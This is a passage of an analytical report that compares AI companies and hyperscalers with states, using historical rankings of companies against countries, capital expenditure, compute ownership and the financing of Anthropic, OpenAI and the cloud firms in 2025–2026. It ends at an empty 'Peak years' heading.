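# AI companies and state-scale power: historical precedents and the effect of competition

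## What does it mean to say that a company rivals a state?

A few private companies train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They and their suppliers spend so much on chips and data centres that they are now often compared with governments. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) starts from the premise that AI developers are beginning to rival sovereign states in political, economic and technical power. Such comparisons predate today's AI companies. In the 1990s, critics of globalisation compared car makers and oil companies with countries, and the literature often cites the East India Company, a British trading firm with its own army.

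The comparison mixes two questions. The question of scale is whether any private company, or small group of companies, has commanded resources this large before. The question of control is whether dividing those resources among several companies makes it less likely that a few people end up deciding things for everybody else. Answering the first settles little about the second. The largest company in history might still answer to courts, regulators, competitors and customers, and a company with modest finances could be dangerous if nobody else could match its technology.

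### The actors

In this report, an AI company is a firm that trains models at or near the best available level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A hyperscaler is a firm that builds very large data centres, usually to rent out compute, the processing capacity that AI companies use to train and run their models. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle are the main American hyperscalers that rent out compute, while Meta builds data centres chiefly for its own services and models. Alphabet is also an AI company, since it owns Google.

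A good deal of the concentration in AI lies outside the firms whose names appear on chatbots. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the specialised chips used in data centres, and TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, manufactures them. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83 per cent by value in the first quarter of 2026, and TSMC's share of the world's most advanced semiconductors at around 90 per cent. By the same paper's figures, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute.

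Governments are the remaining actor. They tax, regulate and subsidise the companies, buy from them, and decide where chips may go. Singh and Reuel point out that a state can also restrict a company's access to the electricity grid, which is a serious threat to a business built on data centres.

### Resources, powers and control

Money, compute and staff are resources, whereas the rights to tax, legislate and use force are powers. The sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly over the legitimate use of force. Control over outcomes is distinct from both resources and these powers. Stead and Hobbs, who also borrow from Weber, define power in this broad sense as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist.

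A company can match a state in one of these respects without matching it in the others. *Top 100 Economies* (Martins, 2026) lists yearly revenue of $638 billion for Amazon and $631 billion for the Australian government. But Amazon cannot tax Australians, write their criminal law or command an army, and its revenue came from customers who were free to shop elsewhere. A company without any formal powers can also get its way against a government that has all of them. Singh and Reuel list several ways it can do this, including lobbying, refusing to hand over data, and threatening to move to a country with weaker rules. *The Power of Business* (Fuchs and Lederer, 2007) makes the general point that the sources of power are likely to be at least partly different for states than for other actors.

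AI may change how readily resources turn into control. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* separates the power to get things done from political power and asks how the first might lead to the second. Large undertakings have so far needed many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million today. Needing so many workers restrains whoever is in charge, who must persuade them that the work is good or at least acceptable. AI systems that did the same work would remove that restraint. A given sum of money would then buy more control than it did in the past, and historical comparisons of budgets would understate the change.

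### Concentration of power and concentration of markets

Power is concentrated when a small group can decide matters for many others without effective checks. This definition allows for degrees, so it is looser than the ones researchers of extreme cases use. Hadshar is concerned with an end state in which a few people make all the important decisions about the future. Stead and Hobbs require that AI enables a small group to acquire power, that the group severely disempowers a majority of people, and that the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Most of what a historian or a competition lawyer would recognise as concentrated power falls short of that.

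The definition depends mainly on what counts as an "effective check". Courts, elections and regulators are obvious examples, and rival companies may be another. Stead and Hobbs add that leaders are also checked from inside, because heads of state have always needed generals and senior officials who could turn on them, and company leaders have needed boards and executives who could do the same. Hadshar notes that no single institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions, so seizing one government would still be only a step towards capturing everything.

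Market concentration is a narrower idea. Economists commonly measure it by the market share of the top few firms, often the top four, and worry about its effect on prices. *How Big Are the Big Multinational Companies?* (De Grauwe and Camerman, 2002) defines economic power as a firm's capacity to charge more than marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. This capacity depends on how easily buyers can switch to a substitute and how many competitors the firm has. A monopolist may have little economic power if new firms can enter the market freely.

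Either of the two kinds of concentration can exist without the other. If ten AI companies each held a tenth of the market, the top four would have 40 per cent between them, and the market would look competitive. But if all ten depended on one chip supplier, or took instructions from one government, very few people might still be able to decide what the ten could do. Conversely, a near-monopoly in some minor product gives its owner high profits but little say over people's lives. One kind can lead to the other, though, as De Grauwe and Camerman describe. A firm with a better or cheaper product drives out its competitors. It then wants to keep new ones out, and since it can rarely do this alone, it invests in politicians who can put up legal barriers.

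### Stocks, flows and double counting

Many claims that a company is "bigger than" a country compare figures that measure different things. A common version compares a company's market value with a country's gross domestic product (GDP), as Singh and Reuel do when they write that Google, Amazon and OpenAI have valuations above the GDP of many small countries. Market value is a stock, the amount investors would pay at one moment for a claim on all the company's expected future profits. GDP is a flow, the value of what a country produces in a year, so comparing the two is like comparing the price of one person's house with another person's salary.

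Comparing a company's market value with a country's GDP can be misleading. Suppose investors value a company at $250 billion, 25 times its yearly profit of $10 billion. A country with a GDP of $250 billion produces that amount every year, while the company's owners receive $10 billion a year. A fair comparison would compare the company's value with the country's total wealth, or the company's yearly output with the country's.

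Comparing yearly figures still leaves a problem, because a company's revenue and a country's GDP measure different things. Revenue is everything customers pay, while GDP is the sum of value added, which for a company is its sales minus what it bought from other firms. De Grauwe and Camerman give the example of a steel company that sells wire to a tyre maker, which sells tyres to Ford, which sells cars to the public. Adding up the three companies' sales would count the wire three times. National statisticians count it once, when the steel company makes it, and credit the tyre maker and Ford only with the value they add. Value added also equals the sum of wages, depreciation and profit before tax, which is how De Grauwe and Camerman calculated it from company accounts.

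A well-known example of the error is the statement "General Motors is bigger than Denmark", printed in the magazine Multinational Monitor in 1996. In 2000 General Motors had sales of $184.6 billion and Denmark had a GDP of $160.8 billion, which would make the company about 15 per cent larger. But General Motors spent roughly $142 billion of its sales on parts, materials and services from other firms. De Grauwe and Camerman found that its own value added was $42.2 billion, about a quarter of Denmark's GDP. In their combined ranking of countries and companies, Denmark comes 25th and General Motors comes 53rd, between the United Arab Emirates and Hungary.

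### The rankings and their critics

The argument over General Motors is part of a longer dispute about lists that rank companies alongside countries. In 2000, Sarah Anderson and John Cavanagh of the Institute for Policy Studies, an American think tank, compared companies' sales with countries' GDP and published the famous finding that 51 of the world's 100 largest economies were companies. When De Grauwe and Camerman replaced sales with value added, the number of companies fell to 37, and only two, Walmart and Exxon, were in the top 50. The 50 largest companies together produced 4.5 per cent as much as the 50 largest countries.

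The economist John Quiggin accepted the correction in principle, but in *Factoid watch* (2003) he was surprised that value added was such a small share of sales. The figure deserves some suspicion, because De Grauwe and Camerman had usable accounts for only a few companies. They averaged value added as a share of sales across three car makers and two oil companies, then applied the result, about 25 per cent, to every industrial firm on the list. For service firms they used 35 per cent. Those ratios may not hold for a software company or a chip designer.

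The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, made its own value-added ranking for the same year and found 29 companies in the top 100, according to UN News' *Nearly 30 transnational corporations richer than many nations, UN study finds* (2002). The two studies also differ on the trend. De Grauwe and Camerman found that the sales of the 50 largest industrial companies grew slightly more slowly than world GDP between 1980 and 2000, while UNCTAD found that the 100 largest companies grew from 3.5 to 4.3 per cent of world GDP between 1990 and 2000. Both may be right, since they cover different periods and sets of firms, but neither is enough to say confidently whether big companies were outgrowing countries.

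Later lists compared company revenue with government revenue instead of GDP. Green (2016), in *The world's top 100 economies*, recalled complaints that an earlier table had compared unlike quantities by putting GDP next to turnover. Global Justice Now, a British campaigning group, used government revenue in 2016 and counted 69 companies among the top 100. Its later release, *69 of the Richest 100 Entities on the Planet are Corporations* (2018), used 2017 figures and found the same number, along with 157 companies in the top 200. The group published the 2018 release to press the British government to back a binding UN treaty on corporations and human rights.

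De Grauwe and Camerman were responding to a different list years earlier, so their correction does not automatically refute this one, but this list has its own weaknesses. It ranks countries by government revenue, which is only part of a country's economy. The World Economic Forum's *How do the world's biggest companies compare to the biggest economies?* (2016) gave the example of Russia, with $216 billion of government revenue and a GDP of more than $1.3 trillion. A country that cuts its taxes falls in the ranking even if its economy is growing. The companies' revenue also still includes the cost of purchased inputs; a supermarket chain, for example, owes most of its revenue to its suppliers. The 2018 release then overstated the result. It called the entities "richest" and said that Walmart, Apple and Shell had accrued more wealth than Russia, Belgium or Sweden, although the data covered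 neither wealth nor whole countries.

The count has changed little under this method. *The 100 Largest Governments and Corporations by Revenue* (Freudenberg) found 63 companies in figures for 2014, and *States versus Corporations* (Babic, Fichtner and Heemskerk, 2017) found 71 in figures for 2016. Martins repeated the count in June 2026 and found 67.

| Ranking | Year of data | Measure for countries | Measure for companies | Companies in top 100 |
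|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Cavanagh | published 2000 | GDP | sales | 51 |
| De Grauwe and Camerman | 2000 | GDP | value added | 37 |
| UNCTAD, in UN News | 2000 | GDP | value added | 29 |
| Freudenberg | 2014 | government revenue | revenue | 63 |
| Babic and colleagues | 2016 | government revenue | revenue | 71 |
| Global Justice Now | 2017 | government revenue | revenue | 69 |
| Martins | published 2026 | government revenue | revenue | 67 |

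Although the total held steady, individual companies moved a lot. Amazon rose from 73rd in the 2016 table to 14th in the 2026 one, and Microsoft from 95th to 46th. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, all absent from the earlier table, were 31st, 69th and 99th in the later one. States still lead the table, taking all of the first twelve places in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, whose company figures come from Fortune magazine's 2025 ranking. Their absence is a reason for caution about using revenue to judge a company's importance in AI.

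Babic and colleagues call their own ranking a "crude proxy for power or influence" and do not discuss De Grauwe and Camerman's figures. Most of their article argues that power lies in relations between particular states and particular companies, so one has to look at what each can do to the other. Sometimes the state has more power, as when it owns the firm. They traced 5,994 cases in which a state held a majority of a company operating in another country, and China was the owner in nearly a fifth of them. In other cases the company has more power, as when it shifts profits to a tax haven. *Who is more powerful states or corporations*, their shorter version for general readers in The Conversation, mentions the American decision to cut off ZTE, a large Chinese telecommunications manufacturer, from its American suppliers. ZTE's revenue did not protect it, because it could not replace what it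 bought from them.

Both camps say that the correlation between size and power is far from perfect, but they disagree about whether corporate power has grown. De Grauwe and Camerman see little evidence that it grew in the decades before 2000. They observe that about half of the largest industrial companies of 1980 had dropped out of the top lists twenty years later, which left them less time to build political connections. Babic and colleagues think there can be no serious doubt that power has shifted towards companies, since firms that operate across borders can choose which rules to live under. Neither set of rankings can settle the disagreement. Turnover at the top is reasonable evidence that particular companies lose power, but it is weak evidence about companies as a class, and a count of large firms doesn't measure what they can make a government do.

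### Measures that can bear the comparison

A company is state-scale when it is comparable with a national government on a stated measure. The measure has to be stated because a company can be stronger on one measure and weaker on another. For example, the review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) says that today's technology companies may lack the East India Company's economic and military power, but suggests that their cultural and political influence is arguably greater.

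For money, the most useful measure is a year's spending as a share of GDP, because both are annual flows. It also works across centuries, since a railway boom and a data-centre boom can each be compared with the economy of its time. The measure best suits capital expenditure, the money a company spends in a year on lasting assets, because GDP counts investment. Such shares also help put large dollar figures in perspective. Hadshar notes that no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world GDP. Comparing a company's spending with a government's tests more directly whether the company can undertake what a state can, although much of any government's budget goes on commitments that it cannot easily drop.

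Share of compute matters particularly for AI because it limits who can train and run the most capable models, and more money does not always buy more compute quickly. Armed force and legal authority cannot be measured in dollars. They depend on whether a company commands soldiers and whether it has the right to tax and judge people or must ask someone who does. Today's AI companies have neither armed force nor this legal authority, while some of the chartered companies, private firms to which a state granted a trade monopoly, had both.

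## How large are the AI companies' resources next to those of governments?

The combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, according to *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper by Van Nieuwerburgh (2026). The paper gives a projection of over $800 billion for 2026, about eight times the 2020 total.

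### Capital expenditure in 2026

The companies' own statements support the forecast. In October 2026 Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion over the calendar year, Alphabet $195 to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135 to $145 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of what the companies tell investors. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported the same figures for Amazon and Microsoft. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (AktienCheck, 2026) gives $92.5 billion for Oracle, though for a financial year that runs to May 2027. The five figures total roughly $820 billion. The four companies other than Oracle spent over $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so most of the money has already been spent.

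These totals depend on what one counts. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times, puts the four companies' third-quarter spending at $207 billion, while Fitzgerald gives over $210 billion. Nearly all of the difference comes from Amazon, for which Fitzgerald includes finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases). Some of the spending also has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for about two-thirds of the company's capital expenditure in the third quarter, and Amazon also spends on warehouses and a delivery network.

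Other omissions make the total too low. It excludes SpaceX, which develops AI models as well as rockets and, according to Finance.ua, planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026. It may also miss data centres that hyperscalers use but don't own. Meta, for example, owns 20 per cent of projects in Louisiana and Texas expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings once they are ready.

Spending will probably rise again in 2027. Amazon, Alphabet and other hyperscalers have told investors so, and Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers will spend as much as $1,163 billion that year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Van Nieuwerburgh, who also counts other builders, estimates that the data centres planned in the United States would cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 per cent of American GDP a year. His estimate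 assumes that developers finish what they have planned, which investors may not allow.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic and OpenAI account for little of these totals because they rent most of their compute. Their rent helps pay for the hyperscalers' data centres, so adding it to the hyperscalers' capital expenditure would count some of the money twice.

Anthropic made its accounts public on 26 October 2026, when it filed a Form S-1, which American law requires before a company offers shares to the public. The annual accounts in an S-1 must be audited, but figures for part of a year need not be. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) reports from the filing that revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2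 billion, according to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

The filing also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Anthropic had raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As the shares rose in value, so did the liability in Anthropic's accounts. This increase made up $72.4 billion of the loss, although no cash left the company. The operating loss, which excludes this increase, was $693 million. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) blames the net loss largely on the cost of computing power, but that cost was only $8.9 billion for the half-year. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) correctly attributes most of the loss to the notes.

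OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, so its figures come from executives' remarks and from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that one such person told Bloomberg that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* adds an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so OpenAI spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares.

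Reports about OpenAI often give its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year and can differ considerably from the revenue it books. Unnamed people cited in *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, put the run rate at $50 billion at the end of November. Four quarters with the same revenue as the third would total only $40 billion. OpenAI calculates its run rate by combining active subscriptions with a projection from recent usage.

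| | Anthropic | Basis | OpenAI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | about $17 billion | company-stated | $10 billion | press-reported |
| Operating loss | $0.7 billion, first half of 2026 | company-stated | $10.9 billion, third quarter, adjusted | press-reported |
| Cash and similar assets | $131.7 billion, 30 June | company-stated | over $130 billion, 30 September | company-stated |
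| Valuation | $1.5 trillion, 18 November | price of share offering | $1.25 trillion, November | company-stated |
| Compute commitments | over $900 billion by 2045 | press report of filing | about $750 billion by 2030 | press-reported |

The two revenue figures are only roughly comparable, because the companies have calculated revenue differently. The valuations change quickly. Anthropic was worth around $2 trillion by the end of its first day of trading, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares later fell below the offer price of $83, but by early December they were 45 per cent above it. OpenAI's finance chief confirmed its valuation in a television interview, as Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars* (2026) reports, but the company had hoped for $1.4 trillion.

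A company can spend the money it raises by selling shares, but not its valuation. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had received $91.6 billion from its public offering, before fees. It received another $26 billion by selling shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

### Ratios to public budgets

The US Congressional Budget Office projected in February 2026 that the federal government would spend about $7.4 trillion and collect about $5.6 trillion in the fiscal year ending that September. Congress authorised about $900 billion for defence in the same fiscal year. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China spent $314 billion on its military in 2024, Russia $149 billion and Germany about $88 billion. The US National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, has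 a budget of about $9 billion a year.

The table uses $800 billion for the five hyperscalers, the lower end of the forecast.

| Company figure | Government figure | Ratio | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers' capital expenditure, 2026 | US GDP, 2026 (about $32 trillion) | 2.5% | The weight of the spending in the economy | The domestic share, since some of the money goes abroad |
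| The same | US federal spending, 2026 | 11% | The group's spending is well below the state's | How much of its budget the state is free to redirect |
| The same | US federal revenue, 2026 | 14% | How much tax it would take to match the companies | Any ability of the companies to raise money by law |
| The same | US defence authorisation, 2026 | about 90% | The two are similar in size | Any military strength |
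| The same | China's military spending, 2024 | 2.5 times | Only one government spends more on its forces | Differences in prices and wages between countries |
| Meta's capital expenditure, 2026 | Germany's military spending, 2024 | 1.5 to 1.6 times | One company can outspend a large state's armed forces | What either gets for the money |
| Five hyperscalers' capital expenditure, 2026 | National Science Foundation, yearly budget | about 90 times | How small public research funding is by comparison | Research funded by other agencies, including the military |
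| Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | A quarter of US federal revenue, 2026 | 2% | AI companies' sales are small next to tax revenue | How fast those sales are growing |

The comparison with defence is the most striking, but it needs the most care because most of a defence budget goes on pay, fuel, maintenance and other running costs, whereas capital expenditure buys only new assets. An army also has the weapons and bases it bought in earlier years. The ratio is good evidence that the hyperscalers can mobilise money on the scale of a great power's military effort, but it is no evidence that they could resist such an effort.

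Adding five companies together also makes each look larger than it is. They have separate owners and compete for many of the same customers. Amazon spends the most, about 3 per cent as much as the federal government. The government will pay roughly $1 trillion in interest on its debt in 2026, more than all five companies together will invest. Several of the companies still easily outspend smaller states, and Meta's planned investment is larger than the military spending of every country except the United States, China and Russia.

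Government budgets for science and AI, however, are smaller than the companies' spending. The five companies together spend the equivalent of the National Science Foundation's yearly budget in about four days. In 2025 the European Union announced a €20 billion fund for very large public-private AI data centres, to be spent over several years. Amazon alone now invests that much in five or six weeks. Governments have far more money than the companies overall, but they have committed very little of it to building AI. A government could decide to commit more, but it would also need chips, sites and electricity.

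### Who owns the compute

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025), Pilz and colleagues found that companies owned about 40 per cent of the total performance in their dataset of AI supercomputers in 2019 and about 80 per cent in 2025. No official register of these systems exists, so they compiled the dataset from company announcements, news reports and existing lists of supercomputers. It covers about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. They estimated each system's performance from the number and type of its chips, and included only systems with at least 1 per cent of the performance of the most powerful AI supercomputer of the time.

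Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Public laboratories usually publicise their machines, while companies often do not disclose theirs, so the true private share may be higher than 80 per cent. Secret military systems would lower it, but nobody outside the governments that run them knows how large they are. The direction of change is more certain than the exact percentages, and it fits Stead and Hobbs's more recent figure of over two-thirds for Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone.

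The largest machine in the dataset in March 2025 was Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 AI chips that the AI company xAI built in Tennessee. Its hardware cost about $7 billion. The largest public machine, El Capitan, had about 22 per cent of Colossus's performance. El Capitan belongs to an American government laboratory and runs simulations for the nuclear weapons programme, which need more precise arithmetic than AI training does. The comparison therefore understates how useful El Capitan is for those simulations, but it is a fair guide to how much it could contribute to training an AI model.

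Private clusters have grown much larger since then. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest in operation. It has a power capacity of about 946 megawatts, while El Capitan draws about 30. Power is a crude measure of computing. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the gap in AI performance is probably wider than the thirtyfold gap in power.

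Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion, whereas the US government's El Capitan supercomputer cost around $600 million. According to Journal du Net, Nvidia has said that OpenAI's current and planned use of its chips totals about 12 gigawatts, which would cost nearly $500 billion to build at Van Nieuwerburgh's price. AI companies and hyperscalers have overtaken governments most clearly in compute. A government that wanted to train a model to match the best available would now have to do so largely on privately owned machines.

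### What the companies lack

Since AI companies cannot tax, their income lasts only as long as customers choose to pay. According to people quoted in Hindustan Times, OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026 but barely grew over the next two months, largely because users were unimpressed by the next model, GPT-6.2. The run rate at the end of November was almost 20 per cent below the company's internal forecast for the quarter.

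The companies have no armies or courts of their own, and they answer to the courts and regulators of states. Anthropic's 2025 accounts include $1.5 billion for settling Bartz, a copyright case brought by authors. Alphabet told investors in October that paying a European Commission fine had reduced its cash flow. Both companies could easily afford these sums, so the payments don't show that the law restrains them very tightly, but neither company could refuse to pay.

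The companies also need money from investors and lenders. On Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. According to Finance.ua, free cash flow (the cash left after capital expenditure) in the third quarter was minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet, minus $2.1 billion at Meta and $18.6 billion at Microsoft.

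The companies can cover the difference by drawing on savings, borrowing or selling shares. The five issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year, LaC News24 reports, and Meta planned to sell up to $95 billion of shares. They also pass some of the cost to outsiders. A separate company may borrow to build a data centre, then repay the loan from a hyperscaler's payments on a long lease. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that such arrangements make the hyperscalers' obligations look smaller than they are.

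The American government borrows far more than this. The Congressional Budget Office projects a 2026 deficit of about $1.9 trillion, more than twice the hyperscalers' capital expenditure. But the government's lenders rely on its power to tax, which doesn't depend on whether any particular investment succeeds. It borrows in dollars, which its central bank can create, so it need never run out of the currency it owes, though creating too many dollars causes inflation. A bankruptcy court also can't hand its assets to creditors. A company's lenders can rely only on its future earnings and the resale value of its assets, and AI chips lose value quickly.

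This advantage belongs to large states that borrow in their own currency. A small country that owes dollars or euros may depend on its creditors as much as a company does. Even a large state pays higher interest when lenders lose confidence, as Britain did in 2022 after announcing tax cuts without saying how it would fund them.

The companies also differ in how much they depend on outside money. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have a shortfall because they have chosen to build so fast. If lenders withdrew, these companies could slow down and fund themselves with cash from their existing businesses, although contracts would limit how quickly. According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet had future purchase commitments of $924 billion at the end of September.

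OpenAI has less room, because its operations themselves lose money. It has over $130 billion, enough to cover losses at the third quarter's rate for about three years, but it has also committed to about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade. Anthropic nearly covers its running costs, but according to Business Today it has promised to pay more than $70 billion for compute over twelve months. That is slightly more than it would earn in a year at the third quarter's pace, so it has to keep growing or draw on the money it has raised. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it might need more financing "sooner than expected", as quoted in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

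Investors have already used some of this influence. Alphabet lost about $500 billion of market value in one day in October, when its earnings disappointed them despite fast growth in its cloud business. OpenAI sought $30 billion in its latest funding round and had raised about half of that by mid-November. Voting control gives founders only limited protection from this influence. Anthropic's seven founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, according to Kahawatungu, so other shareholders cannot outvote them, but they can still refuse to buy more shares when the company next needs money.

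## Has private investment on this scale happened before?

The belief that AI investment is unprecedented comes largely from Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that it will take about 3.6 per cent of American GDP a year until 2032, a larger share than railways took in the late nineteenth century. Based on this figure, Mint describes AI as on track to become the "biggest economic bet in U.S. history".

### From one campus to $10.3 trillion

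Van Nieuwerburgh starts from the cost of a single campus that draws 200 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads take about a sixth of the power, and the rest can run about 1,170 racks of Nvidia chips. The computing equipment costs about $5.6 billion, the building $2.2 billion and the power infrastructure $0.4 billion. The total is $8.2 billion, which gives his figure of $41 billion per gigawatt.

He then estimates how many gigawatts developers will build. In his central case, reported in EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), 182.8 gigawatts start operating in the United States by 2032 and another 117.2 gigawatts later. He assumes developers never complete the remaining 226.9 gigawatts, which is 43 per cent of what they plan. The country has about 57 gigawatts today, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic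 risks in US, researcher says*, and would have roughly four times that by 2032.

At the 2025 price, 182.8 gigawatts would cost $7.5 trillion. The total is $10.3 trillion because he assumes that the cost per gigawatt rises by 4 per cent a year, and because developers will spend some of the money for later projects before the end of 2032. Spread over eight years, this is about $1.3 trillion a year, or 3.63 per cent of an average GDP of about $35 trillion. The figure covers buildings, power and equipment regardless of who owns them, which is one reason it exceeds the hyperscalers' capital expenditure.

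His assumption about economic growth makes little difference. In a Brookings interview (transcribed in Chinese by 许 in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*), he said that even real growth of 4 per cent a year would only lower the share to about 3 per cent. The number of gigawatts matters much more. He measures data centres by their power, not the computing they do, so better chips don't reduce his total. He defends this by arguing that people use more computing when it gets cheaper. That has generally been true, but it doesn't guarantee demand for 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032.

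Prospect mentions concerns that the estimate is inflated, since it is higher than the hyperscalers' own numbers. Demand is another reason for caution. CNA reports Van Nieuwerburgh's calculation that the industry would need about $3.7 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to earn the expected return, while OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in around $100 billion a year. Their revenue would have to grow by about 80 per cent a year until 2032.

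### How firm are the historical averages?

The table lists the averages from Van Nieuwerburgh's September 2026 paper next to those from his March 2026 draft.

| Boom | Average share of GDP a year, September | Average share of GDP a year, March | Who mainly paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canals | 0.66% | not included | State governments |
| Railways | 2.24% (1870–1890) | 2.4% (1865–1890) | Private investors, helped by public land grants |
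| Electrification | 0.5% | 1.1% (1905–1925) | Private utilities |
| Interstate highways | 1.1% | 1.6% (1956–1973) | Taxpayers, largely through fuel taxes |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1.1% (1996–2003) | 0.8% (1996–2003) | Private investors |
| AI (projected) | 3.63% (2025–2032) | 2.8% (2025–2032) | Private investors, helped by state tax breaks |

The revisions cut electrification's share by more than half and widened AI's margin over the railways from about a sixth to more than three-fifths. With changes this large, the order of the smaller booms is not very reliable, though both versions put AI first and railways second.

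The railway and AI averages also cover different things. Van Nieuwerburgh acknowledged in the interview that he had combined historical figures calculated on different bases, and that the railway figure omits locomotives and rolling stock. The AI figure includes computing equipment, which is mostly chips and accounts for two-thirds of a campus's cost. Excluding that equipment would lower the AI average to about 1.2 per cent of GDP, roughly half the railways' share. It makes more sense to add trains to the railway figure, because a data centre needs chips just as a railway needs trains. Trains would need to have made up nearly two-fifths of all railway investment for the railways to match AI. The AI projection probably stays ahead, though by less than the table suggests.

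Railway building also lasted much longer. At 2.24 per cent of GDP a year for twenty years, it added up to about 45 per cent of one year's GDP, while eight years of AI investment at the projected rate would add up to 29 per cent. Justin Fox, in an October 2025 Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives, points out that Americans still rely on some railway infrastructure from 1873, and doubts that today's AI chips will be much use in a decade. AI companies will have to spend part of their future budgets replacing old chips.

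### Projected and actual spending

Estimates of actual spending are much lower than the projection. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, puts the hyperscalers' capital expenditure at 1.4 per cent of GDP in 2025, and Fox cites an estimate of 1.3 per cent for AI data centres in the same year. The energy analyst Nat Bullard gives a figure of about 2 per cent, but for technology infrastructure more generally (Energy Central, *Nat Bullard’s annual “State of Decarbonization” report reveals a massive capex peak*). Some readers have nevertheless treated the projection as already achieved, including Talking Points Memo, whose *The AI Economy* calls AI "already" the biggest infrastructure build in American history.

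Goldman Sachs estimates American AI investment in 2026 at $581 billion, or 1.8 per cent of GDP, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Investment Eyed At $1 Trillion In 2026*. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) rounds this to 2 per cent and adds that it is a tenth of all business fixed investment. The estimate is well below the five hyperscalers' planned capital expenditure, which is 2.5 per cent of GDP. Financial Express' *Goldman Sachs pegs global AI investment at $1 trillion in 2026* attributes the difference to Goldman's method, which subtracts what the hyperscalers were already spending in 2022, before the boom, leaves out what they invest abroad, and adds other companies' spending in the United States. The method relies on assumptions about where the money goes, but Goldman Sachs reports that two cross-checks also gave just under $600 billion.

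On any of these estimates, AI investment has already passed the averages for highways and telecoms as a share of GDP. It has also passed the railways' average of 2.24 per cent if one uses the hyperscalers' figure of 2.5 per cent, but not if one uses Goldman's 1.8 per cent. Both figures are well below the average of 3.63 per cent that Van Nieuwerburgh projects. If AI investment was 1.4 per cent of GDP in 2025 and between 1.8 and 2.5 per cent in 2026, it must average more than 4 per cent from 2027 to 2032 to meet that projection.

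Other forecasters expect less. Goldman's economists forecast 2.5 per cent of GDP in 2027 and 2.8 per cent in 2028. Slok reports a consensus of about 3 per cent in each year from 2027 to 2029 for the hyperscalers. These forecasts cover fewer builders than Van Nieuwerburgh's, which accounts for some of the gap. Goldman also expects growth in the hyperscalers' spending to slow from about 100 per cent in 2026 to 12 per cent in 2028, according to Al Bayan's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027*. It would be hard for spending to reach 4 per cent of GDP if growth slowed that much.

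### Peak years

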